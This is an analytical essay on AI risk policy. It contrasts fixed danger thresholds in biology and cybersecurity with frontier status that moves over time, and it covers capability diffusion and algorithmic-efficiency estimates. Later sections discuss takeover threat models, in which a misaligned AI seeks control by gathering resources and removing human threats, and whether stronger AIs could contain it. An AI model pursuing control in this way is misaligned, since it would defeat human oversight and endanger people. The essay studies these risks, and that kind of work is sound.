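# Absolute danger thresholds and relative frontier status in AI

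## What a danger threshold is and what "frontier" means

AI developers and regulators classify models by danger thresholds and by frontier status, which are easy to confuse. A danger threshold is a fixed level of capability at which a model makes a specified severe harm, such as a biological attack, substantially easier or more likely. The frontier is the best capability that exists at a given moment, so it moves up whenever a developer releases a more capable model. People call a model "frontier" when it is at or near that level.

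When the world's most advanced model is the first to cross a danger threshold, a rule aimed at frontier models covers every dangerous model for a while. Other developers later reach the same level, usually after the leaders have moved further ahead. Their models are as capable as the one that first caused concern, but a rule aimed only at the frontier doesn't cover them.

"Capability" here means what a model can do, as measured by tests, when a competent person prompts and equips it. This can differ from what the model will do for an ordinary user. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model, reports that GPT-5 refused every prompt when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it a set of multi-step biology tasks. SecureBio also tested a "helpful-only" version of the same model, which lacks the training to refuse, and it substantially outperformed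 experienced humans. The helpful-only result is the measure of capability. For its hacking tests, OpenAI gave the model a Linux machine with standard attack tools and cautioned that better tooling could raise the scores, so they are probably lower bounds.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). European and American law sets some thresholds in this unit. Training compute measures an input, and Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) noted in *Frontier AI Regulation* that good data and new algorithmic ideas can also bring a model to the state of the art, so two models with the same training compute can differ a good deal in capability.

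Training produces a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps them on its own servers, where it can monitor users, refuse requests or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it after release.

### Two danger thresholds in OpenAI's wording

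OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In each field it tracks, it defines a High level for capabilities that significantly increase the risk from an existing route to such harm, and a Critical level for capabilities that open a route with no real precedent.

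A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the relevant field. OpenAI measures the help against what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, other companies' later releases don't affect whether a model reaches the level. If the baseline were the best tools on the market today, each new model would make the level harder for the next one to reach, and a model could fall below it merely because a rival had caught up.

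A model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity in two ways. The first is to find previously unknown flaws (zero-days) and write working code that takes advantage of them (exploits), at all levels of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems, using tools but without human intervention. The second is to devise a novel attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, designates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at this level.

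Neither level depends on how a model compares with its rivals. Both require judgement, since "meaningful" help and "many" systems are not quantities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) only that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it took another three and a half weeks of testing to reach a firm view. A company can also change its own threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the framework was on its way, although Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still described the April 2025 text in late October. The threshold is fixed in the sense that a competitor's new model cannot change it.

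### Three definitions of "frontier"

Anderljung and colleagues (2023) define frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. This definition does not depend on how a model ranks against others. But because nobody could reliably predict which models would turn out to be dangerous, they proposed treating models that advance the state of the art as potentially dangerous and, as a first attempt, identifying those models by their very large training compute.

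Using models that advance the state of the art as a stand-in for dangerous ones was reasonable at the time. Anderljung and colleagues judged that no model then in use appeared to have dangerous capabilities, so the first dangerous model would probably be a new one that outperformed the rest. But the stand-in is relative and the definition is absolute, so a model stops advancing the state of the art once a better one exists, yet still meets the definition for as long as it could do severe harm. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this problem. They expected that, once someone had identified systems with dangerous capabilities, it would become possible to pick out training runs likely to produce the same capabilities without state-of-the-art results.

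Their category also leaves out narrow models, however dangerous. Their example is a drug-discovery system that researchers set to look for toxic molecules. It found more than 40,000 candidates, including some known chemical weapons.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model relative to other models. It must be a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on a range of ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. The Forum, a non-profit that AI companies fund to work on safety practices, uses this definition to decide who can join. It deliberately made the definition broader than "the current best" to bring in more companies.

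*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent inspection of AI companies. It counts general-purpose models and systems as frontier if their performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The definition uses performance rather than compute or spending because capabilities are more directly related to risk.

The last two definitions are nearly equivalent. Let S(t) be the best score that any model had reached by date t. Under Brundage and colleagues' definition, a model with score c is at the frontier as long as c is at least S(t − 12 months). Under the Forum's definition, c must exceed the best score among other models that were widely deployed by that earlier date. S never decreases, and c stays the same unless someone alters the model. So as long as progress continues, every unaltered model eventually leaves the frontier and, on the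 same measure, never returns.

This can happen quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines results from many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. The start-up Thinking Machines released a model called Inkling on 15 July 2026, and it scored 148.73. The best model that had been out for a year by then, OpenAI's o3-pro, stood at 147.51, so on the index Inkling passed the Forum's test. On 7 August GPT-5, at 150, completed twelve months of its own. Inkling had been a frontier model for 23 days. (Epoch's 90% interval for Inkling runs from 145.82 to 150.63, so the exact day means little.)

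Brundage and colleagues have a decent reason for defining the category by rank. They want auditors to focus on the least understood systems, which are the most capable ones because they are new. They also expect the lessons to help with less capable models that run into similar risks later. A moving window therefore seems about right for finding new dangers. It is much worse for tracking dangers that testers have already found, because a model that leaves the window is still in use. From here on, "frontier" means only the best capability at a given moment, without the one-year allowance.

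### GPT-5, a year on

GPT-5 took the lead on Epoch AI's index on 7 August 2025, scoring about two and a half points above the previous best. Epoch sets its scale by fixing GPT-5 at 150 and an older model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. In October GPT-5 Pro, which spends more computation on each answer, scored slightly higher, but the difference was well within the error bars. On 18 November Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro passed both more clearly, at 153.06. In the data Epoch took on 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 162.48, and some forty models from ten developers scored higher than GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra came out within days of that date. On 9 September Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm with its own index, ranked it joint first with Claude Fable 5.1.

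GPT-5 can lose frontier status without being changed. It was no longer the best model by November 2025 at the latest. Under the two twelve-month definitions, it remains a frontier model for another year, until 18 November 2026, or until about six weeks earlier if GPT-5 Pro counts as a separate model.

In biology and chemistry, however, OpenAI decided at release to treat the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High. It called the decision precautionary, saying it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The test results help explain this uncertainty. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, GPT-5 scored 41.4%, against 22.6% for human experts who answered questions matched to their specialities. That margin is large, but answering questions about laboratory work is not the same as guiding a beginner through it.

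Gemini 3 Pro's release didn't change those scores, however they should be interpreted. A person could get as much help from the same GPT-5 weights a year later as in August 2025, and perhaps more if someone had built better tools around the model. If OpenAI's caution was justified when it released GPT-5, it was still justified when forty models were ahead of GPT-5.

Epoch's index can't replace the biology tests, either. OpenAI's older o3 scored 42.0% on the virology test, about the same as GPT-5, although it was three points behind on general capability. So the forty models above GPT-5 on the index are not necessarily above the biology threshold, and finding out requires testing them.

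OpenAI placed the whole GPT-5 series below its High threshold for cybersecurity. The security firm Pattern Labs tested the reasoning version, which solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The firm judged that the model would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

### The four combinations

A model can be at the frontier or behind it, and above or below a given danger threshold. GPT-5 has been in all four combinations, because it is on different sides of the danger thresholds for biology and cybersecurity, and because it fell behind the frontier even though the model itself stayed the same.

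| | At the frontier | Behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| **Above the threshold** | GPT-5 in biology, August 2025 (on OpenAI's precautionary treatment); GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, September 2026 | GPT-5 in biology, September 2026; GPT-6.1 Terra in cybersecurity, October 2026 |
| **Below the threshold** | GPT-5 in cybersecurity, August 2025 | GPT-5 in cybersecurity, September 2026 |

Frontier models above a danger threshold get most of the attention, and any sensible rule covers them. A frontier model below every threshold may still deserve testing, since nobody knows in advance that it is below. Models behind the frontier and below every threshold raise no concern about this kind of harm. The hard case is a model behind the frontier but above a threshold, which is the subject of the rest of this discussion.

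GPT-6.1 Terra is a clearer recent example than GPT-5 because OpenAI made a definite finding. The company's own assessment was that Terra meets the Critical level in cybersecurity, as Help Net Security reported in October 2026. Terra costs a tenth as much as Astra per token (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). OpenAI puts it on a par with Astra on one benchmark of professional tasks, but still recommends Astra or another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, for the most complex coding. Terra solves about half of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a hard coding benchmark. It therefore met the Critical level within two months of the first model to do so, despite being cheaper and some way short of the best at difficult programming.

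Terra is also a mild example because its maker had already built protections for Astra and kept them for Terra. Another developer that reaches the level later may have no such protections, and if it publishes the weights, no one can add protections to copies people have already downloaded.

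## Why harm follows an absolute level, and when it depends on relative position

GPT-6.1 Terra reached the same danger threshold as GPT-6 Astra, but later. Whether a later model deserves the same worry as the first depends on how the harm comes about. For many harms, there is a short argument that it does:

1. To cause a particular harm, someone has to complete certain tasks.
2. A model that can do those tasks, or guide a person through them, enables the harm for anyone who has the model and whatever else the harm takes.
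3. A better model elsewhere does not take that ability away.
4. Other developers reach the same level later.

If all this is true, every follower that reaches the level creates the danger again, in new hands.

Suppose a criminal group wants to lock up a hospital's records and needs a working exploit for the hospital's software. In January only one model can write it. A year later that model ranks tenth, and six developers have models that can write the exploit. If the hospital hasn't updated its software, the original model is as dangerous to it as before, and the group can now choose from six developers' models.

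### Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's versions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives an early version of the argument, covering technology in general. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at policing and at cooperating with each other. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

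Bostrom's main example is a world of "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had also found that a bomb could be made from just some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard could keep quiet, but other people would have the same idea. A government could ban nuclear physics, but physicists would try to guess the reason for the ban, and scientists abroad would find the secret anyway. Once many people knew it, a catastrophe would require only what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the small fraction of people who would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. A government's much better bombs would make no difference, because the threat of retaliation doesn't stop such people.

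Bostrom thinks one actor's extra caution would do "basically nothing" where destruction has become too easy. If the danger is a hidden accident, he thinks the first developer's caution could help, but only if incautious actors don't quickly follow with the same technology before the world has found some protection.

The history of nuclear weapons supports only part of this argument. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States, and Bostrom reports that without its spies it would have needed only another year or two. But 73 years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and no other group was known to have ever had one. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. An AI model can provide knowledge and planning but not materials, so where materials are the bottleneck, a follower that reaches the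 dangerous level adds less danger than the argument suggests.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of advanced AI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence would kill everyone if its goals were wrong, so its developers have to get them right on the first try. He describes the dangerous level by what the AI could do, without mentioning how it compares with other AIs. One of his examples is an AI that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself.

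Yudkowsky then argues that nobody can solve the problem by declining to build such a system. AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he expects five other actors to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading actor can. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they only delay this, because weaker actors need less and less computing power to do the same. He adds that the leader can't solve the problem by building a weak, safe system either, because that doesn't stop a rival from building a dangerous one.

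The two years and the five actors seem to be guesses. Yudkowsky gives no derivation for them, and elsewhere in the same essay the followers take six months, a year or three years. He concludes that the leader must use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. A commenter on the post, evhub, replied that the point about followers was "just answering a particular bad plan", the plan of simply deciding not to build. That seems right. Yudkowsky shows that voluntary restraint by a few developers eventually fails, which leaves open whether governments could enforce a wider restraint, for example by controlling chips.

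Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) present a simple model of the same sequence in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. A developer with a very large budget is the first to reach some capability X. A company with a moderate budget reaches it later, and eventually an individual does. By then the first developer is well past X and may have discovered a second dangerous capability, Y. The world can then face a new danger from the leader and an older one from everybody else at the same time.

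### How risk adds up across several holders

The numbers in this part are invented for illustration. Suppose each developer with a dangerous model (a "holder") has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. With n holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the total is 1% for one holder, 4.9% for five and 18.2% for twenty. Bostrom notes that this kind of probability approaches one as the number of actors grows.

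If a leader and five followers each carry a 1% risk, the total risk is 5.9%. If the leader's safety work cuts its own risk to 0.1%, the total falls only to 5.0%. If the leader's risk stays at 1% and each follower halves its own, the total falls to about 3.5%. With no followers, the leader's tenfold cut would have removed nine-tenths of the total risk.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions, and two of them are easy to doubt.

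The first assumption is that the chances are independent. Suppose instead that all the danger comes from one criminal group that tries every holder in turn, and that its skill varies from year to year. One year in a hundred it is good enough to get past a holder rated at 1%, and one year in a thousand past a holder rated at 0.1%. The total risk then equals the highest risk of any single holder, so twenty holders at 1% are no worse than one. The leader's caution alone still doesn't lower the total, because the group goes to a follower instead and the total stays at 1%. The leader's caution has its full effect when the followers copy it, because every holder's risk then falls together.

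The second assumption is that every crossing of the threshold is equally dangerous. The first crossing may be much more dangerous than later ones because nobody has prepared for it. If the first holder's risk is 5% and each of five later holders adds only 0.1%, a tenfold cut in the leader's risk lowers the total from 5.5% to 1.0%. In that case, safety work at the leading developer deserves most of the attention.

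| Invented assumption | Total yearly risk before the leader's tenfold cut | Total after it |
|---|---|---|
| No followers yet, leader at 1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Five followers at 1%, independent | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| Five followers at 1%, one shared attacker | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Five followers that copy the leader's precautions | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| First crossing at 5%, five later ones at 0.1% | 5.5% | 1.0% |

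The most accurate row probably depends on the harm. An exploit for a single flaw is most dangerous before anyone has fixed the flaw, so the first crossing of the danger threshold matters a lot. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen doesn't become less dangerous in the same way.

Who counts as a holder depends on where the harm comes from. Yudkowsky's catastrophe comes from the developer's own system, so the holders are developers. Bostrom's comes from people who use the technology, so the holders are everyone with access. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If the share were exactly one in a million, and a model really gave its users the means to cause catastrophe, the chance that at least one of ten thousand unrestricted users belonged to the residual would be about 1%. With a million users it would be 63%, and with ten million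 it would be close to certain. One follower that publishes its weights can therefore add more danger of this kind than several that keep theirs closed and monitor their users.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of ill-intentioned people would reduce the risk of civilisational devastation by only 5% or 10%. He doesn't know how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with a given technology. It might take one with an engineered plague, or several hundred with city-destroying bombs. So he spreads his uncertainty evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of ill-intentioned people lowers it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the number needed could lie anywhere across three orders of magnitude, halving has a 10% chance of changing the outcome. If it could lie anywhere across six, the chance is 5%.

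These arguments do not establish how large the risk per holder is. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, a catalogue last revised in 2024, includes a version of Bostrom's argument in which AI is the dangerous technology or produces it. The listed counter-argument is that this raises the chance of such a scenario, "but not massively". A related entry on lone actors notes that large projects have until now needed many people's labour, which hinders any project most people would refuse to join, and that AI could remove this obstacle. The listed objection is that this describes an effect without giving its strength. Both objections are fair. If p is one in a million, the risk from twenty holders is still small, and the argument for watching followers is only as strong as the evidence that a model above the threshold adds a serious risk.

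### Thresholds are bands

The argument so far is simplified, because whether a model can do the tasks is rarely a yes-or-no matter. Pilz and colleagues note that most performance thresholds are gradual. Language models, for example, went from incoherent to coherent text quickly, but not in a single jump. Likewise, a model that guides a novice through a difficult procedure will succeed some of the time, and a better model will succeed more often.

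A danger threshold is a band of capability across which an attack's chance of success rises from slight to substantial. The core of the argument still holds if its first two premises are about this chance. A given level of capability gives an attempt some chance of success, and a better model elsewhere doesn't change that chance. But two models above a threshold need not be equally dangerous. An attack using a follower's model that has just entered the band may work one time in ten, while one using the leader's newest model would work half the time.

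The difference shrinks when people can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of at least one success. This pattern underlies Bostrom's two descriptions of a world that is too easy to wreck. In one, moderate harm is extremely easy to cause, so many incidents occur. In the other, extreme harm is moderately easy to cause, so one incident is enough. He compares two imaginary technologies that each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. If they make a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If they make a germ that can kill billions from one release, he expects civilisation to be destroyed within a few years. A developer or regulator should set the threshold lower in the band when a single success would do more harm.

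Because the threshold is a band, people will disagree about where a particular model stands in it. OpenAI faced this kind of uncertainty when it decided to treat GPT-5 with precaution in biology. A developer behind the frontier can use the same uncertainty to argue that its model falls just short of the threshold, and outsiders will find that hard to refute without testing.

### Defences and tools move the level

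The level of capability that a harm requires doesn't depend on who leads the rankings, but it can change over time. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) uses "recipe for ruin" to mean a simple, cheap and immensely destructive procedure. He argues that whether such recipes exist depends on accidental facts about the world, as well as on the laws of physics and the available technology. For example, whether a given molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on how well people's existing immune systems can make antibodies against it.

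Defences such as vaccines, software updates and customer checks by companies that make DNA to order raise the level of capability an attacker needs. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, the period of danger begins when someone discovers an easy way to make nuclear bombs, and it ends when protection becomes affordable or people lose the ability to make the bombs. If neither happens, the danger is permanent. A follower's model that arrives after such a period has ended doesn't bring the danger back, even if it is as capable as the model that first caused concern.

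Other changes lower the level. Bostrom's examples include machines that synthesise DNA, and laser methods for enriching uranium, which could reduce the energy and the size of plant needed to make weapons material. He also expects that a new destructive technology may be hard to use at first and take several years to become something an average person could master. The software that people build around a model can also lower the level. As the level falls, a model that was below it at release can end up above it without any change to its weights, long after the model has left the frontier. A rule that requires testing only at release would miss this.

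Some people doubt that many dangerous levels exist. Nielsen calls one such view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that we are extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even with policing and global cooperation as weak as they are now. He sees a continuum between this and Bostrom's hypothesis, and thinks much of the disagreement over catastrophic risk comes from where people fall on it. On the friendly view, the premises are sound but rarely apply, because the capability level required for most catastrophic harms is out of reach.

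The absence of ruin so far may be weak evidence about how safe a world would be in which many people have access to a capable scientific assistant. One argument for the friendly view is that if ruin were easy to cause, it would have happened already, which Nielsen finds reasonable up to a point. But billions of years of chance have explored almost none of the possible molecules and devices, whereas someone who understands the subject well can search directly for the dangerous ones.

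### Contests, where the gap matters

Some harms depend on a contest between attackers and defenders, so a better model elsewhere matters because the other side can use it. In a simple description, the chance that an attack succeeds depends on a − w·d, where a is the capability of the attacker's model, d is the capability of the tools defenders have in use, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. That chance depends only on the attacker's absolute capability when w is 0, and only on the gap between a and d when w is 1.

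Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first dangerous model scores 100 when defenders' tools also score 100. A year later a follower's model reaches 100, but the defenders' tools have reached 120. If w, the weight given to the defenders' progress, is 0, the follower's model is as dangerous as the first one was. If w is 1, it is only as dangerous as a model scoring 80 would have been against the old defences, and if w is one half, as a model scoring 90. The third premise in the argument amounts to the claim that w is close to 0, which is false for some harms.

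Computer security is the clearest case of a high w. Pilz and colleagues suggest that defenders could use advanced models to find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Once a flaw is fixed, attackers can't exploit it with any model. They also point out that a leader has more computing power, so it can run more copies of its models for defence even when its best model is hardly better than anyone else's. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity partly reflects this because it requires success against "hardened" systems, so it becomes more difficult to reach as defenders use better tools to harden their systems.

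But d is the capability of what defenders actually use, which can be far behind the frontier. The hospital in the earlier example may be running software that nobody has updated for three years, so it doesn't benefit from a leading developer's model that could have found and fixed the flaw. Frontier models protect only organisations with the money and staff to turn the models' fixes into installed updates, and the others face something close to the absolute case.

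Persuasion also depends on relative capability in some settings and absolute capability in others. Pilz and colleagues name law and entertainment as fields where value comes from beating an opponent, because lawyers try to defeat each other's arguments and entertainers compete for a fixed pool of attention. An election campaign has both features, so a side that uses last year's model against this year's can lose ground even though its own model has got no worse. Fraud is different, because the victim often hears only from the swindler. The release of a better model doesn't protect a lonely person who gets a hundred skilful messages from a swindler, unless a filter using that model catches the messages first.

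In relations between states, a gap in capability can itself create danger. Bostrom describes a "safe first strike", in which one side could destroy the other's nuclear weapons before they were launched and so has a strong incentive to attack. Many nuclear strategists believe that the superpowers' relationship became more stable in the mid-1960s, once both had missiles that could survive an attack, especially on submarines. The danger depends on how well one side can find the other's weapons relative to how well the other can hide them. Bostrom notes that advances in sensors, data processing, AI and drones are now threatening to undermine deterrence, above all for states with small arsenals. In this kind of contest, a follower that catches up may lower the risk, whereas the argument about absolute levels predicts that it would raise it.

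The hardest case is an AI that seeks control for itself. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), a shorter account of Yudkowsky's case, places the danger "in the task itself". It argues that almost any plan for achieving a superhumanly difficult technical goal works better if it also gathers resources and removes threats, and that humans are both a resource and a threat. An AI able to find and carry out such plans is therefore dangerous regardless of its personality. The essay's threshold is absolute, roughly the ability to do science and engineering across the board at the level of capable humans, but it explains the outcome by a "decisive advantage" in science over humans, which is relative.

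Absolute and relative measures of danger agree as long as humans have no AI help, since human ability hardly changes from one year to the next. They disagree when humans have AI systems stronger than the one trying to take over. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post expects many AI services, each only slightly more powerful than the last, so that no single system would have an overwhelming advantage. Others replied that AIs could read each other's code, copy themselves and pass on what they learn directly, so coordination might be easy for them. A further reply was that early systems may not be able to do this unless their developers train them for it.

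Stronger AIs protect people from a weaker one only if the stronger ones work reliably for humans. In that case, a trailing developer's misaligned model (one with goals its developers didn't intend) is mostly a containment problem. Otherwise, it is one more danger among many. Yudkowsky expects developers to fail to make stronger AIs that work reliably for humans, so he thinks a lead protects people only if the leader uses it to stop everyone else.

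### Sorting the harms

The table sorts the main harms by reasoning about how each one works, rather than by any measurement of w.

| Harm | Account that fits better | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a known biological or chemical weapon | Absolute | The steps stay the same, and better models give little protection to people already exposed |
| Attack on software that its owner has not updated | Absolute | Fixes that nobody installs don't help |
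| Attack on a well-defended network | Mostly relative | Defenders can find the same flaws first and watch for intruders |
| Fraud against one person | Mostly absolute | The victim usually has no adviser of equal skill |
| Mass persuasion in an open contest | Mostly relative | Rival messages compete for the same attention |
| First strike between states | Relative | The danger lies in the gap, so catching up can reduce it |
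| An AI seeks control where no stronger AI opposes it | Absolute | Human ability is a nearly fixed opponent |
| An AI seeks control among stronger AIs | Relative, if the stronger ones work for humans | They can detect it and outcompete it |

Several of the contests become absolute cases when the defender is absent, slow or poor, so the absolute account applies to more real victims than the description of a contest suggests. The same follower's model can therefore be harmless to a bank and dangerous to a small town's water company.

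In some fields, attack is so much easier than defence that a better model can't make up the difference. Even if defenders in biology have better models than attackers, a follower's model therefore won't necessarily become less worrying each year. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein predictor, an AI system that works out the shapes of proteins, which may still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker system. Even if it found a cure in an afternoon, people would have to test it, manufacture it and get it to patients while the illness spread, and a stronger model does little to speed up those steps.

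In biology, defense depends mostly on protections put in place before an attack. Bostrom lists closer monitoring of laboratories, checks on the customers of biotech suppliers, better detection of outbreaks and improved air filtration. These raise the level of capability an attacker needs, whichever model the attacker has. A leader's better models may help people build such protections sooner, which is one use of a lead. But w stays close to 0 on the day of an attack, so a model two years behind the frontier is still just as dangerous to a city that hasn't installed the filters.

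## How a fixed capability becomes cheaper to reproduce

Training a program to label photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing for the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to have matched its performance for a tenth of that. Pilz and colleagues cite these figures to explain how a capability that only the richest developer can afford at first becomes affordable to others.

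### From money to performance

Their model follows a developer's money through two conversions. Hardware price performance, f_h, converts an investment of i dollars into a compute budget of b operations:

b = f_h(i)

Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts those operations into performance p:

p = f_a(b)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives p = f_a(f_h(i)), or p = f_c(i) for short. Performance here means a direct technical measure, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. The analysis assumes that the developer has enough data and that a capability such as writing exploits appears once performance passes some level.

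Reproducing a given level of performance becomes cheaper as AI chips improve and as better algorithms and training data reduce the number of operations required. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or 1.4x a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a slightly slower rate of 1.3x a year.

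These improvements shift the whole curve on a graph of performance against money. Each year, a given level of performance costs less (the access effect, a horizontal shift) and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect, a vertical shift).

Both effects appear in the sequence Pilz and colleagues describe, in which a large investor, then a company, then an individual reaches the same capability. Each one's spending stays constant. The table illustrates the sequence with invented scores. Each tenfold increase in money or efficiency adds one point, efficiency rises tenfold each period, and a dangerous capability X requires 4 points.

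| Time | Large investor (spends 1,000) | Company (spends 100) | Individual (spends 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The large investor reaches X at time 1, the company at time 2 and the individual at time 3, without anyone spending more. The large investor is still two points ahead of the individual at the end, so its lead has not shrunk even though X has spread to everyone. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between the first and the later arrivals a "critical period" and expect it to usually be short.

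In reality, leading developers spend more each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about 5x a year. This widens the leader's lead but doesn't delay the company or the individual, because when they reach 4 points depends only on their own budgets and on efficiency. The illustration also assumes that everyone benefits equally from new algorithms and uses only models they have trained themselves. Both assumptions are false, which affects the timing.

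Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found the same pattern in data on 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. They compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, corrected for lucky guesses. The best score rose from 30% to 85% while the compute behind the best model grew about 5,000-fold, and the extra compute alone could account for the whole rise. The smallest model from a major developer to score 15% needed one-fiftieth as much compute at the end of the period as at the start. The compute figures for large closed models are outside estimates, but the main results held without those models.

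### How fast the requirement falls

The length of the critical period depends mostly on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports published estimates ranging from 3x to 60x a year.

An early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months.

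The usual estimate, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), is that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 3 each year. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that this compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is equivalent to a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. It excludes post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions, reason through problems or use tools.

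In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that the training compute needed for a fixed capability fell by about 6x a year. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, C, using 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that C = k log F + b, where F is training compute, k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

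The three families contain only twelve models in total and give different values of k, which measures how much compute raises capability. When k is low, the method attributes more of the observed progress to efficiency. Llama 2 alone implies an efficiency gain of 4x a year and Llama 3.1 alone implies 20x, while the full range of estimates runs from 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

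The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's index, it takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The median across scores is a 16x fall in compute each year, and a weighted average is about 60x. The paper's overall estimate is 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

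Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. MIRI measures how quickly developers can repeat what someone else has already done, including gains from post-training and from learning from stronger models. Ho and colleagues wanted to know how fast the leaders' own methods improve, so they excluded models they knew had learned from stronger ones. A follower trying to match a known dangerous level is in the situation MIRI measures, so 3x looks too low for this purpose.

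However, MIRI's method is noisy. It gives a yearly gain of 2x at one score and 30,000x at another. In the comments on the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic pointed out that developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some computation from training to use. Both inflate the estimate. The critic also blamed the high result on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, but withdrew that objection after the author removed them and still got an average of 44x and a median of 16x. For one score, the critic forecast a fall of about 13x in the year to September 2026, against the author's 20x, but warned that the measure itself overstates real progress.

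Falling prices suggest a lower rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looks at what users pay for a given benchmark result, using only open-weight models, where profit margins are thin. After adjusting for the fall in hardware prices, it finds a gain of about 3x a year. This gain is in running models rather than training them, so it doesn't directly test the other figures.

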